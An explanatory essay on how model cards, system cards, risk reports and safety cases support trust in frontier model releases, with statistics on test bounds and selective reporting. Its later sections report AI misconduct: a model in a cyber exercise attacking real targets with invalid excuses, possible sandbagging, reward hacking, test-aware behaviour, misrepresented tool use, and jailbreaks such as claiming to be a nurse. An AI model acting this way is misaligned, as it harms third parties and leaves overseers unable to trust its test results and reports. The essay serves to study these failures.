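# Which parties need which evidence to trust a frontier model deployment

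## The parties, the documents and the release they concern

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance of its time, such as the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. A single model can write code, answer medical questions and draft letters, and nobody, including its developer, has a full list of what it can do. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, so they count the arithmetic operations used in training. *California SB 53* (2025), a state transparency law, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, a tenth as many. The EU's Code of Practice explains how companies can comply with the Act. The drafters of its safety chapter wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they expected the chapter's duties to apply to only about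 5 to 15 companies.

Deployment means putting a model to use. In external deployment, people outside the company get the model through an app, a programming interface or a download. In internal deployment, only the company that made the model uses it, for instance to write software or run research. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the safety policy of Claude's developer, Anthropic, singles out models used heavily inside AI companies, because such a model would have the opportunity to manipulate how its successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge their safety. Anthropic uses "deploy" for both kinds of use. California's law uses it only for making a model available to third parties, and covers internal use in separate provisions.

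Six parties decide whether to rely on a deployment. The developers, who train and test the model, decide what to fix before anyone else gets access to it. The company's internal risk committee, which at some companies is just two or three executives, decides whether to approve the release and on what conditions. External auditors decide whether to vouch for the company's claims. Regulators decide whether to permit a deployment, where the law gives them that power, or to order a correction afterwards. Downstream deployers, such as a firm that sells record-keeping software to hospitals, decide whether to build a product on the model. Affected people decide whether to use it and, if it harms them, whether to contest the result. Many of them never chose the model. For example, a job applicant may not know that an employer ran the application through one.

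These decisions have little in common, yet most of the six parties use the same public document, partly because of where the documents came from.

### From model cards to safety cases

The oldest of them is the model card, a short standard document on one model's intended uses, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed it after a series of embarrassing discoveries. For example, the researcher Joy Buolamwini found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and others then showed that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. Nobody had checked for this before the products went on sale. A model card is one to two pages long and has nine parts. The first four cover basic facts about the model, its intended uses, the factors that might change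 its performance, such as skin type or lighting, and the measures chosen to track them. The next two describe the data used for testing and for training, the seventh gives the results, and the last two cover ethical questions and any remaining warnings or advice. The most important content is the test results for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups, since a good average can hide a bad result for older women with dark skin.

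Mitchell and colleagues also listed who would read the card and why. Engineers would check whether a model suited their product, policymakers would learn how it might fail, and "impacted individuals" could use the card to pursue remedies. So they hoped from the start that one document would serve everybody. That was reasonable for their two example models, one that detected smiles in photographs and one that detected toxic comments. A smile detector's error rates can fit on two pages because it has only one job, whereas a frontier model has many.

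Model cards spread quickly. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 of them and found that having one had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays a concern that the format suits practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs. The cards also varied in quality. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, compared two cards by Meta. The card for LLaMA broke the training data down by source, with percentages, while the card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. The agency noted that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer is being deliberately vague or does not know the details.

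System cards grew out of a different complaint, that a card about a single model does not show how a company uses it. A company may, for example, use one image classifier both to remove harmful posts and to recommend pleasant ones. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) therefore introduced a card for the whole system that ranks posts in the Instagram feed, which the company hoped both experts and non-experts would understand. The paper behind it, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), defined the card as an overview of a system's components, how they interact and what data they use. Days later, *System Cards for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) used the same name for a scorecard of the results of a formal audit. That second meaning did not catch on, so a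 system card is now a company's own account of its system, and the name does not imply that an outsider has checked it.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, brought the format to generative AI. It wrote a system card for DALL·E 2, an image generator that a limited number of trusted users could try from April 2022, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, set the pattern for frontier models. It credits both model cards and system cards as its inspiration, and covers measures outside the model, such as use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. It still lists bias as a danger, but also lists weapons, cyberattacks and the risk that a model might copy itself and gather resources. More than 50 experts helped to test for these dangers. A system card in this sense is the longer report that a developer publishes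 with a release, covering capabilities, risks, safeguards and tests. Developers decide for themselves what their current system cards contain.

A card describes one release, but not what the company would have done if the results had been worse. A safety framework covers that in advance. It is a written policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Other developers followed voluntarily, and California then made frameworks mandatory for the largest of them. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for a framework, along with a "Model Report" that applies it to each model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares that report to a model card, while a speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* calls the reports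 "basically system cards". Because these names are used loosely, it is safer to go by what a document contains.

Risk reports are the newest of these documents. A company uses one to argue how much risk its models together pose at a given date. Anthropic published a forerunner in February 2026, the "external-facing version" of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and later that month added regular risk reports to its framework. It now promises one every three to six months, whether or not a new model is due. Each covers all of Anthropic's public models, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. In a risk report, unlike a system card, the company has to give its view of the total risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. GovAI welcomes the reports but notes that the evidence is still mostly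 the company's own.

A safety case, which is stricter in form, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power were writing safety cases long before AI companies took an interest. The author starts with a main claim ("this model cannot do serious damage in this setting"), breaks it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each and the conditions under which it holds. AI Usage Cards' *AI Documentation Frameworks Compared* lists regulators and the people who decide on deployment as the intended readers. Anthropic's framework includes a similar recommendation, that developers "make a strong argument" for safety at each threshold.

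| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Law or custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The model's developers | People choosing or using a model; regulators | Custom, though California accepts one as a vehicle for its required disclosures |
| System card | The company that releases the model | In practice all six parties | Custom in form; California requires part of the content |
| Safety framework | The company's leadership | Staff, regulators, the public | Custom from 2023, later law in California for large developers; part of the EU's Code |
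| Risk report | The company's own experts | Executives, board and staff; outside reviewers; the public, with redactions | Custom |
| Safety case | The developer's safety staff | Regulators and whoever approves the deployment | Custom for frontier models |

Documents often have more than one version. Anthropic promises to give an unredacted copy of each final risk report to at least 200 employees, give a lightly redacted copy to the rest of its regular-clearance staff, and publish a version that marks where text is missing. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) distinguish documentation from transparency, since a company may record a fact carefully and never show it to the people who need it. They reviewed 37 proposed formats and 21 empirical studies and concluded that no single format can serve all readers equally well. They also found little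 direct evidence that documentation of any kind improves how organisations govern AI, so the idea that it does is plausible but still mostly a hypothesis.

### The chain of claims

A complete safety document, whatever its title, must connect six things. A threat model describes who or what could cause which harm, and how. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the company must add safeguards or make a new decision. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons. Test evidence shows whether the model has reached the threshold. A safeguard makes the harm less likely or less severe. Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and the decision is what the company does given that risk. Anthropic's required contents for its risk reports follow roughly this order.

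In an invented example, a company fears that its new model could help an untrained person break into the control network of a town's water supply. Under the company's framework, any model that solves more than ten of twenty practice break-ins needs stronger safeguards. With its refusals switched off, the model solves thirteen. The company adds a filter that blocks requests for this kind of help, and its hired testers get past the filter in 6 of 400 attempts. Some risk remains that a real attacker will do the same. The risk committee releases the model to customers whose identity the company has checked, and holds back the public version.

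The figures in that story mean little on their own. Whether thirteen out of twenty is alarming depends on the threshold, which is arbitrary unless the practice break-ins resemble real ones. Six in 400 is only 1.5%, but an attacker may be able to try many times. If each attempt succeeds independently at that rate, someone who tries fifty times has a better than even chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.985^50 ≈ 0.53). The residual risk therefore depends on whether the company closes an account after a few blocked requests, which neither test measured.

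Published documents have often described evidence and safeguards without saying what would prevent a release. The GPT-4 card had plenty of evidence and a long account of safeguards, including comparisons between an early version of the model and the launched version. OpenAI could not measure the results against a published framework because no company had one in March 2023. Readers could see that the safeguards had helped, but not what result would have stopped the release.

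### Starting from the reader's decision

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) propose starting with the decision that each reader has to make. Both spent decades on corporate sustainability reporting, which also had many kinds of readers. They argue that investors need to know about a company's finances to allocate capital, governments need to know about effects on society to make and enforce rules, and civil society groups need to know about effects on people to defend them. Some readers care about the model, some about the system around it and some about the corporation, so a single report will not satisfy them all.

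Wallace and Allison-Hope take a test from financial reporting for what belongs in a report. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's primary users. A benchmark score may therefore be material to a researcher or a customer but close to useless to an investor, who would learn more from knowing where the serious risks are and who on the board is responsible for them. Both authors have a stake in the matter, since Wallace works at Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has drafted disclosure recommendations for companies, and Allison-Hope has it as a client. Much of their work concerns investors. Investors, insurers and academic researchers all read safety documents, but mostly to make decisions about a company or a field of study rather than about whether to rely on a particular release.

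NTIA had already argued in 2024 that form should follow audience, and suggested offering the same information at several depths. The materiality test adds a reason to leave things out, but that reason is hard to apply to system cards. Financial reports have an agreed primary user, the investor, while a system card has at least six candidates, and an item that is irrelevant to five of them may determine the sixth's decision. Allison-Hope and Wallace also want standard formats so that readers can compare companies, but a standard format limits how far anyone can tailor a report to its reader. The harder problem is who applies the test. Only the company knows what it omitted, so a reader cannot check whether the missing item would have changed the decision. Someone else has to see the full version, and that person needs a different kind of evidence from the reader who relies on the result.

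## How one test result supports different decisions

Suppose a company adds a filter to stop its chatbot from recommending dangerous doses of medicine. Testers send 3,000 questions about doses, no dangerous answer gets through, and the company reports "0 failures in 3,000 tests" in its system card. That result may reassure a parent who wants to know how much paracetamol to give a child. But it is too little evidence for a pharmacy chain that is considering putting the chatbot in its app, and it is almost useless to the company, which expects a billion such questions.

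An external auditor gets even less from the line, because the auditor must check whether it is true, and that requires the questions, the answers and the marking scheme. Someone who has already taken a wrong dose on the chatbot's advice needs the record of that conversation, which an average over 3,000 others can't replace.

### Trust in a stated claim

Trust is selective, as the philosopher Onora O'Neill pointed out in her 2002 BBC lectures. In the excerpts published as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, she says she might trust her doctor to diagnose a sore throat but not a heart attack, and her bank with her current account but not her life savings. People who talk about trusting a company, or AI, in general leave out these differences, and opinion polls average over them. O'Neill also argued that people need trust because every guarantee is incomplete, so the practical problem is to find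 evidence for placing it well.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in terms of a "contract", meaning a specific commitment about a model's behaviour. A person trusts the model if they believe it will keep the contract and accept the risk that it won't. Trustworthiness is the model's ability to keep the contract, and either can exist without the other. Trust is warranted when trustworthiness causes it, which can be checked by asking whether the person's trust would fall if the model were made worse at keeping the contract.

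Trust in a model is unwarranted if it rests on an attractive interface, even if the model happens to be good. Companies with large budgets tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but someone who trusts a model for its interface would go on trusting it after a secret swap for a bad one.

Trust in a deployment is warranted when people rely on a stated claim for a stated use, and their reliance depends on whether the claim is true. The claim must be precise enough for a test to prove it false, such as "The filter lets through fewer than one dangerous dose per 1,000 questions from adults using the app in English" rather than "The chatbot is safe." Most readers cannot run that test, so they depend on somebody else's. Jacovi and colleagues call this extrinsic trust, and it requires a good test as well as a good model. O'Neill described how officials in public services picked indicators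 that were easy to measure, which gave schools a reason to choose the exam board with the easiest exams. A company that wants to report a good result in its system card has a similar reason to choose easy questions.

### No failures in 3,000 tests

A system can pass every test and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that 3,000 independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^3000. That chance is about 5% at p = 0.1% and smaller at any higher rate, so statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For n tests without a failure, the bound is approximately 3/n, a shortcut that works well once n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations.

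The same 0.1% means very different things to readers who ask different numbers of questions.

| Reader | Questions about doses | Expected failures at a rate of 0.1% | Failure-free tests needed to bring that down to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 20 | 0.02 | 60 |
| Pharmacy chain | 1 million | 1,000 | 3 million |
| The company | 1 billion | 1 million | 3 billion |

The user's chance of getting at least one dangerous answer in twenty is about 2% at worst. That may be acceptable for a mild painkiller, but hardly for insulin. The pharmacy chain cannot rule out a thousand dangerous answers, so it might send questions about the riskiest drugs to a pharmacist. The company cannot rule out a million dangerous answers, and it would need a million times as many tests to lower that limit to one.

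The true failure rate, however, may be far below the upper bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. Here, a company that staffs for a million failures might leave too few people for a worse problem. The paper recommends being "candid" instead, by using everything one knows. In this case the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumptions. A uniform prior, one standard way to express complete ignorance about the failure rate, gives an average estimate of 1 in 3,002, or about 333,000 failures in a billion. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives half as many.

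According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The researchers used a small set of queries to forecast the risk across a much larger one. A model's answer varies from one attempt to the next, so each query has its own probability of producing a bad answer, even if no test has caught one yet. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The highest probability expected in a set, plotted as −log(−log p), rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers measured each query's probability and used the ten highest to extend this line. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true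 risk. This is a large improvement over counting failures, but 90,000 queries is still far fewer than a deployed model processes in a day.

### What must be true for the bound to hold

The arithmetic is sound only if the test questions resemble the real ones. The rule of three also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If only 60 of the 3,000 questions concerned children, the bound for children would be 3/60, or 5%. For the parent who found the system card reassuring, the rate of dangerous answers could then be as high as one in twenty, fifty times the maximum implied by the headline figure.

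A few difficult questions can also account for much of a model's dangerous error. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), 34 models answered 200 radiology questions under six set-ups. When they answered from memory, they made high-risk errors 12.0% of the time on average, but on the fifteen worst questions the rate ranged from 53% to 97%. A test without those fifteen questions would have made the models look much safer. Users could not have relied on the models' stated confidence to spot the dangerous answers, since it averaged 87.8 on those and 94.9 on the correct ones.

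The bound also needs 3,000 separate questions. Testers who ask 100 questions 30 times each learn a lot about those 100, but can only conclude that at most about 3% of other questions would reliably cause a failure. Asking each question only once gives little information about how often that question causes a failure. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure rates started near zero and settled at their true level only after a moderate number of repeats.

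Testers also have to recognise failures when they occur. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the program that marks the chatbot's answers catches only half of the dangerous ones, the bound doubles to 0.2%. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), about 6% of the answers from the model GPT-OSS were gibberish. A researcher studying harmful content might not count those as failures, but the pharmacy chain would.

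OpenAI has tried to make its tests resemble real use by running them on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had the new model write another. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then checked the forecasts against real use after release. Across several releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Such forecasts are far more useful to a company than a score on invented questions.

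The forecast is less useful to other readers. Williams and colleagues left out conversations from business accounts and from the programming interface, which a pharmacy chain would normally use to connect its app, so the forecast would not cover the chain's customers. The method also cannot measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and at that rate a billion questions would still produce 5,000 failures. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot use the method on recent private conversations. When its researchers tried public chat records instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is probably still good enough to catch a large increase.

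Even perfectly realistic test questions reflect only what people ask today. Once the filter is in place, some people will look for ways around it, such as claiming to be a nurse, and whatever works may spread online. A phrasing that appeared in none of the 3,000 tests could then become common within a day. Because the failure rate can change in this way, more tests would not settle what it will be. Jones and colleagues likewise restricted their misuse forecasts to attackers who do not adapt. The bound is therefore much more informative about parents' honest questions than about attempts to get around the filter.

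Finally, the model that people use has to be the one the testers tested, running in the same environment. This condition can fail even if nobody retrains the model. The largest error in Williams and colleagues' forecasts concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2, 21 times as many. Most of the gap came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. A pharmacy chain that adds its own instructions and connects the chatbot to its stock database changes the environment far more than those differences did. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so even an exact copy of the environment may not be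 enough.

### Who issued the report

All of this assumes that the line in the system card can be trusted. A reader should also ask how likely the company would have been to publish the same line if the model were unsafe.

Imagine 1,000 models like this one, of which 900 are safe, so that a reader starts out 90% sure of any one of them. A careful tester issues a favourable report for 95% of the safe models and 5% of the unsafe ones. That makes 855 reports on safe models and 5 on unsafe ones. By Bayes' rule, the reader of a favourable report should now be 99.4% sure:

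P(safe | report) = (0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05) ≈ 0.994

Suppose companies run many tests and publish only the favourable results, so that 60% of unsafe models get a favourable report. There are still 855 favourable reports on safe models, but now 60 on unsafe ones, so a reader who sees such a report can be only 93.4% sure that the model is safe. The remaining doubt is about eleven times as large as before, even though the report may be identical in both cases. This can happen without anyone lying, because if an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing any one test, a company that runs eighteen independent tests has a 60% chance of getting at least one pass to publish.

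The strength of a report therefore depends on how often safe models get one, divided by how often unsafe models do. This ratio is 19 for the careful tester and about 1.6 for the selective company. It also measures how well trust based on the report would track whether the model is safe. If the ratio were 1, safe and unsafe models would be equally likely to get a report, and trust based on it would be as unwarranted as trust based on an attractive interface.

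Readers who start with different beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same test result. A regulator who gives the model an even chance of being safe would be 95% confident in its safety after reading the careful report, but only 61% confident after reading the selective one. The company's executives, who were already at least 90% confident, may find either report convincing. This difference is a good reason to bring in an outside auditor, but only if the auditor passes fewer unsafe models than the company would. O'Neill asked of auditors, "are they trustworthy?", and thought the question of who guards the guardians had no complete answer. An expert's approval can justify a layperson's trust, but the expert may have nothing at stake if the model fails, as Jacovi and colleagues note.

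### When silence is bad news

The lack of a favourable report is also evidence. With the careful tester, 45 safe models and 95 unsafe ones get no favourable report, so a model without one has a 32% chance of being safe. With selective reporting, the chance is 53%, because many more of the unsafe models get favourable reports.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published a more hopeful argument, that companies will voluntarily reveal even bad results. Suppose five companies have models with safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is best, and each can publish its true score or say nothing. If all stay silent, readers will assume each has the average score, 3, so the companies with 4 and 5 gain by publishing. Readers then infer that a silent company has 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so the company with 3 publishes as well. That leaves 1 and 2, which average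 1.5, so the company with 2 also publishes. Only the company with 1 is still silent, and readers can infer its score.

If companies behaved this way, nobody would need a disclosure law, but the argument depends on strong conditions. Readers must be able to verify the scores, or the worst company will claim a 5. Publishing must also have little downside. If the downside is equivalent to 0.6 points, the company with a score of 2 will not publish to raise its reputation by 0.5, so two companies will stay silent. For some safety tests the downside is large, because the details would help an attacker. Readers must also know that a silent company has a result to hide, but a frontier developer may never have run the test. Finally, readers must be sceptical enough to assume the worst.

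*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game that met most of these conditions. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it to another player, the receiver, or withhold it. Lying was impossible and revealing was free. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should reveal it, and receivers should guess 1 when the sender withholds the number.

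Senders revealed good numbers but withheld bad ones. This was sensible because they expected receivers to guess too high when a number was missing, and on average they were right. Many receivers were not sceptical enough unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. For example, suppose a sender withholds a 1 when other senders withhold only 1s and 2s. A receiver who thinks this through guesses 1.5, while one who infers nothing from the silence guesses 3.

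The result about feedback matters for frontier models, although a game with numbers is very different from a system card and a regulator's staff may be harder to fool than the players were. A regulator who reads many system cards, and later sees incident reports, gets some practice in judging what a gap means. A parent with a question about paracetamol gets no such practice and may never learn that a test was missing. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, concluded that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". For system cards, policymakers could do that by requiring every company to mark each test on a fixed list as published, withheld or never run, so that readers could notice the absence of tests they had never heard of.

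## What developers need to know before they release a model

Developers see the test results before anyone else, and only they can still change the model. A customer mostly needs to know how often the model fails. The teams that train it, test it and build its safeguards also need to know why, because they can't work out what to repair from a 2% failure rate alone. They therefore use records that rarely leave the company, such as checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) and full transcripts of the runs that went wrong.

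### Finding the upper limit of ability

Some tests measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. A model that refuses such requests would score close to zero even if it knew how to help, so developers test a version that doesn't refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls this version "helpful-only", while OpenAI calls it "railfree". Removing refusals is one part of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can.

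Low scores need the most explaining because they can understate a model's ability. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 practice tasks in biology. The transcripts show that 25 of the 60 failures were leftover refusals, 15 happened because a software tool crashed, and 20 happened because the model lacked the knowledge. Its real ability then lies somewhere between 40% and 80%, up to twice the headline score, and the developers must fix the tool and remove the refusals before they can narrow that range.

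A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of November 2026, did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) worried that the model might have recognised the tests and held back, although he had no direct evidence of this. Developers cannot tell from the score alone, so they have to look at the model's reasoning and internal activity.

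Scores also depend on how much reasoning the model does before it answers. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August, it tested capabilities at the highest reasoning setting, to get an upper bound, and safety at the lowest, which is closest to the vast majority of use. Testing safety at the lowest setting is sensible for estimating what most users will see, but it could miss a failure that appears only after long reasoning.

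Outside specialists do some of this work. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test of whether a model can get past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. The railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol did better than any model SecureBio had tested before, and found an approach that evades certain screening systems but would be inconvenient in practice. The developer's safeguard team needs a step-by-step account of that approach to block it, but most other readers need only the one-sentence summary.

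### When a safeguard fails

Safeguard testers look for jailbreaks, which are phrasings that make the model comply with requests it should refuse. The safeguard team needs the exact wording of every successful jailbreak, and it needs to know which layer let it through. The layers are the model's own refusals, any safety instructions the app adds, and any classifier, a separate program that can block the exchange. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but it handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions that the claude.ai app adds. So the weakness was in the model and the app made up for some of it, which people who only use the app don't need to know.

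Repairs have side effects, and a stricter classifier tends to block more harmless requests too. Anthropic accepted some wrongly blocked requests in Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at cyberattacks. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than before and adjusted what they refuse, but Mowshowitz thinks this solved only part of the problem. Developers need to test a repair like this with new jailbreaks as well as old ones, since the model may have learned to recognise only the old ones.

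### Nine runs out of 43

Developers also test how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. They need more than a failure rate from these tests, as an incident in July 2026 shows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, as they normally did then, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on.

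A 21% failure rate is enough reason for a customer to keep such a model off the open internet. To fix the model, Anthropic had to know what caused those nine failures, so its staff went through one transcript in depth and then the other eight. There were at least two possible explanations. The model might have mistaken real people for part of the simulation, in which case clearer instructions might be enough. It might also have attacked them even knowing they were real, which would mean the fault was in what it had learned during training.

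The transcripts were not enough to show which explanation was right, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) therefore rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and ran it again with variations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. This is strong evidence that an honest mistake does not fully explain its behaviour. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

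Developers can next look for a cause in the training itself. If a snapshot from early in training behaves well and a later one does not, they can search the tasks in between for one that rewarded the bad behaviour. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reviewed training data for signs that the model was thinking about its grader, and for reward hacking, in which a model earns credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Developers also need to know how closely a test resembles the training, because a model that has practised on similar traps may pass a new one without having become more trustworthy in general. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note clarifying which conduct tests it had built after training.

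A model that recognises a test can behave better or worse than it would in real use. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's November model, a pipeline of AI systems examined the model's internal activity during a large automated audit. In 43% of transcripts, it found that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives almost no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Suppose the audit had found misconduct in 1% of transcripts. If the model behaved well in all of the 43% because it recognised a test, and would misbehave in real use as often as it did in the other 57%, the rate in real use would be about 1.8% (1 / 0.57). If the model instead misbehaves more when it believes that nothing is real,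 as Mythos 5 may have done in the AISI exercise, the rate would be below 1%. Outsiders have only the 43% figure, but developers can investigate the effect by making the same scenario more or less realistic and comparing the results.

### The biology verdict on Mythos 5.2

Developers then compare these results with the thresholds in their company's framework. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. A model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September Anthropic judged, with "some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

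Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams worked with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first and 14 of the 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for reports made with the earlier model Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also kept making errors of judgement, such as citing barely relevant research and overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work.

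Mythos 5.2 saved people a lot of time on plans that would probably not have worked. The time savings are estimates, since nobody measured people working without the model. Anthropic's verdict depends mainly on the plans' low feasibility and the poor judgement, which seems right for a threshold about replacing experts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have changed it. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra could modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, a job that would take weeks in a real one. It acknowledged that it had not yet set a threshold for a worrying result.

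Mowshowitz's larger doubt is about timing. Each model does a little better than the last, but he expects a step change at some point, when someone works out how to get around the ways these models fail. He is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

Suppose a project has five steps, all of which must succeed. A model gets each of the first four right 95% of the time and the fifth only 2% of the time, so the whole project succeeds in 1.6% of attempts (0.95^4 × 0.02). If the next model, or a clever user, raises the success rate on the fifth step to 80%, the project succeeds 65% of the time. The chance of success has grown fortyfold, but the average score per step has gone from 76% to 92%, which looks like ordinary progress.

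Scoring the feasibility of whole plans, as Anthropic's graders did, should catch a jump of this kind once a model has made it. It gives little warning beforehand, and no warning of a workaround that somebody finds after release. The teams in the exercise also reported significant operational problems, some of which came from the product and its tools rather than the model. Better software could remove those problems without new training. Developers therefore need to record where each attempt failed, and whether the cause was missing knowledge, poor judgement or a faulty tool. A score of 3 out of 10 is much more reassuring if it reflects poor judgement throughout than if it reflects one missing step.

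OpenAI gave two leading experts in pandemic science a railfree GPT-6.2 Astra and asked them to draw out dangerous ideas with simple, open-ended prompts. According to passages quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the experts concluded that the model struggles to combine known concepts into new threats. Two people make a small panel, but they found much the same weakness as Anthropic did, using a different method. Anthropic itself takes sudden change seriously in another area. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists as a limitation the possibility that capabilities relevant to misaligned behaviour change suddenly with scale.

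### What reaches the system card

Developers use their evidence to decide whether to release a model, as the next section explains, and then summarize it in a public system card. The summary can be much shorter than the original evidence. The two pandemic experts wrote an internal report, but the public received only a two-sentence verdict because specific findings could have drawn attention to dangerous ideas.

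Even so, the cards are long. Anthropic's September card is about 210 pages long. It has 49 pages on alignment, meaning the model's own conduct, 40 on capabilities, 31 on the thresholds in the safety framework, and 27 on the model's welfare. The November card follows the same order through the alignment section. It covers both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are one model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Fable is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity and is for approved organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is available as linked web pages and as a PDF, which has 16 pages on biology alone.

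| | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 |
| Main parts | Training; framework thresholds; cybersecurity; safeguards; safety of agents; alignment; model welfare; capabilities | Safety overview; training data; internal deployment; framework thresholds and safeguards; model behaviour; alignment and monitoring |
| Threshold verdicts | Below CB-2 in biology; misalignment risk "low" | "Critical" in cybersecurity; "High" in biology and chemistry; Astra alone "High" in AI self-improvement |
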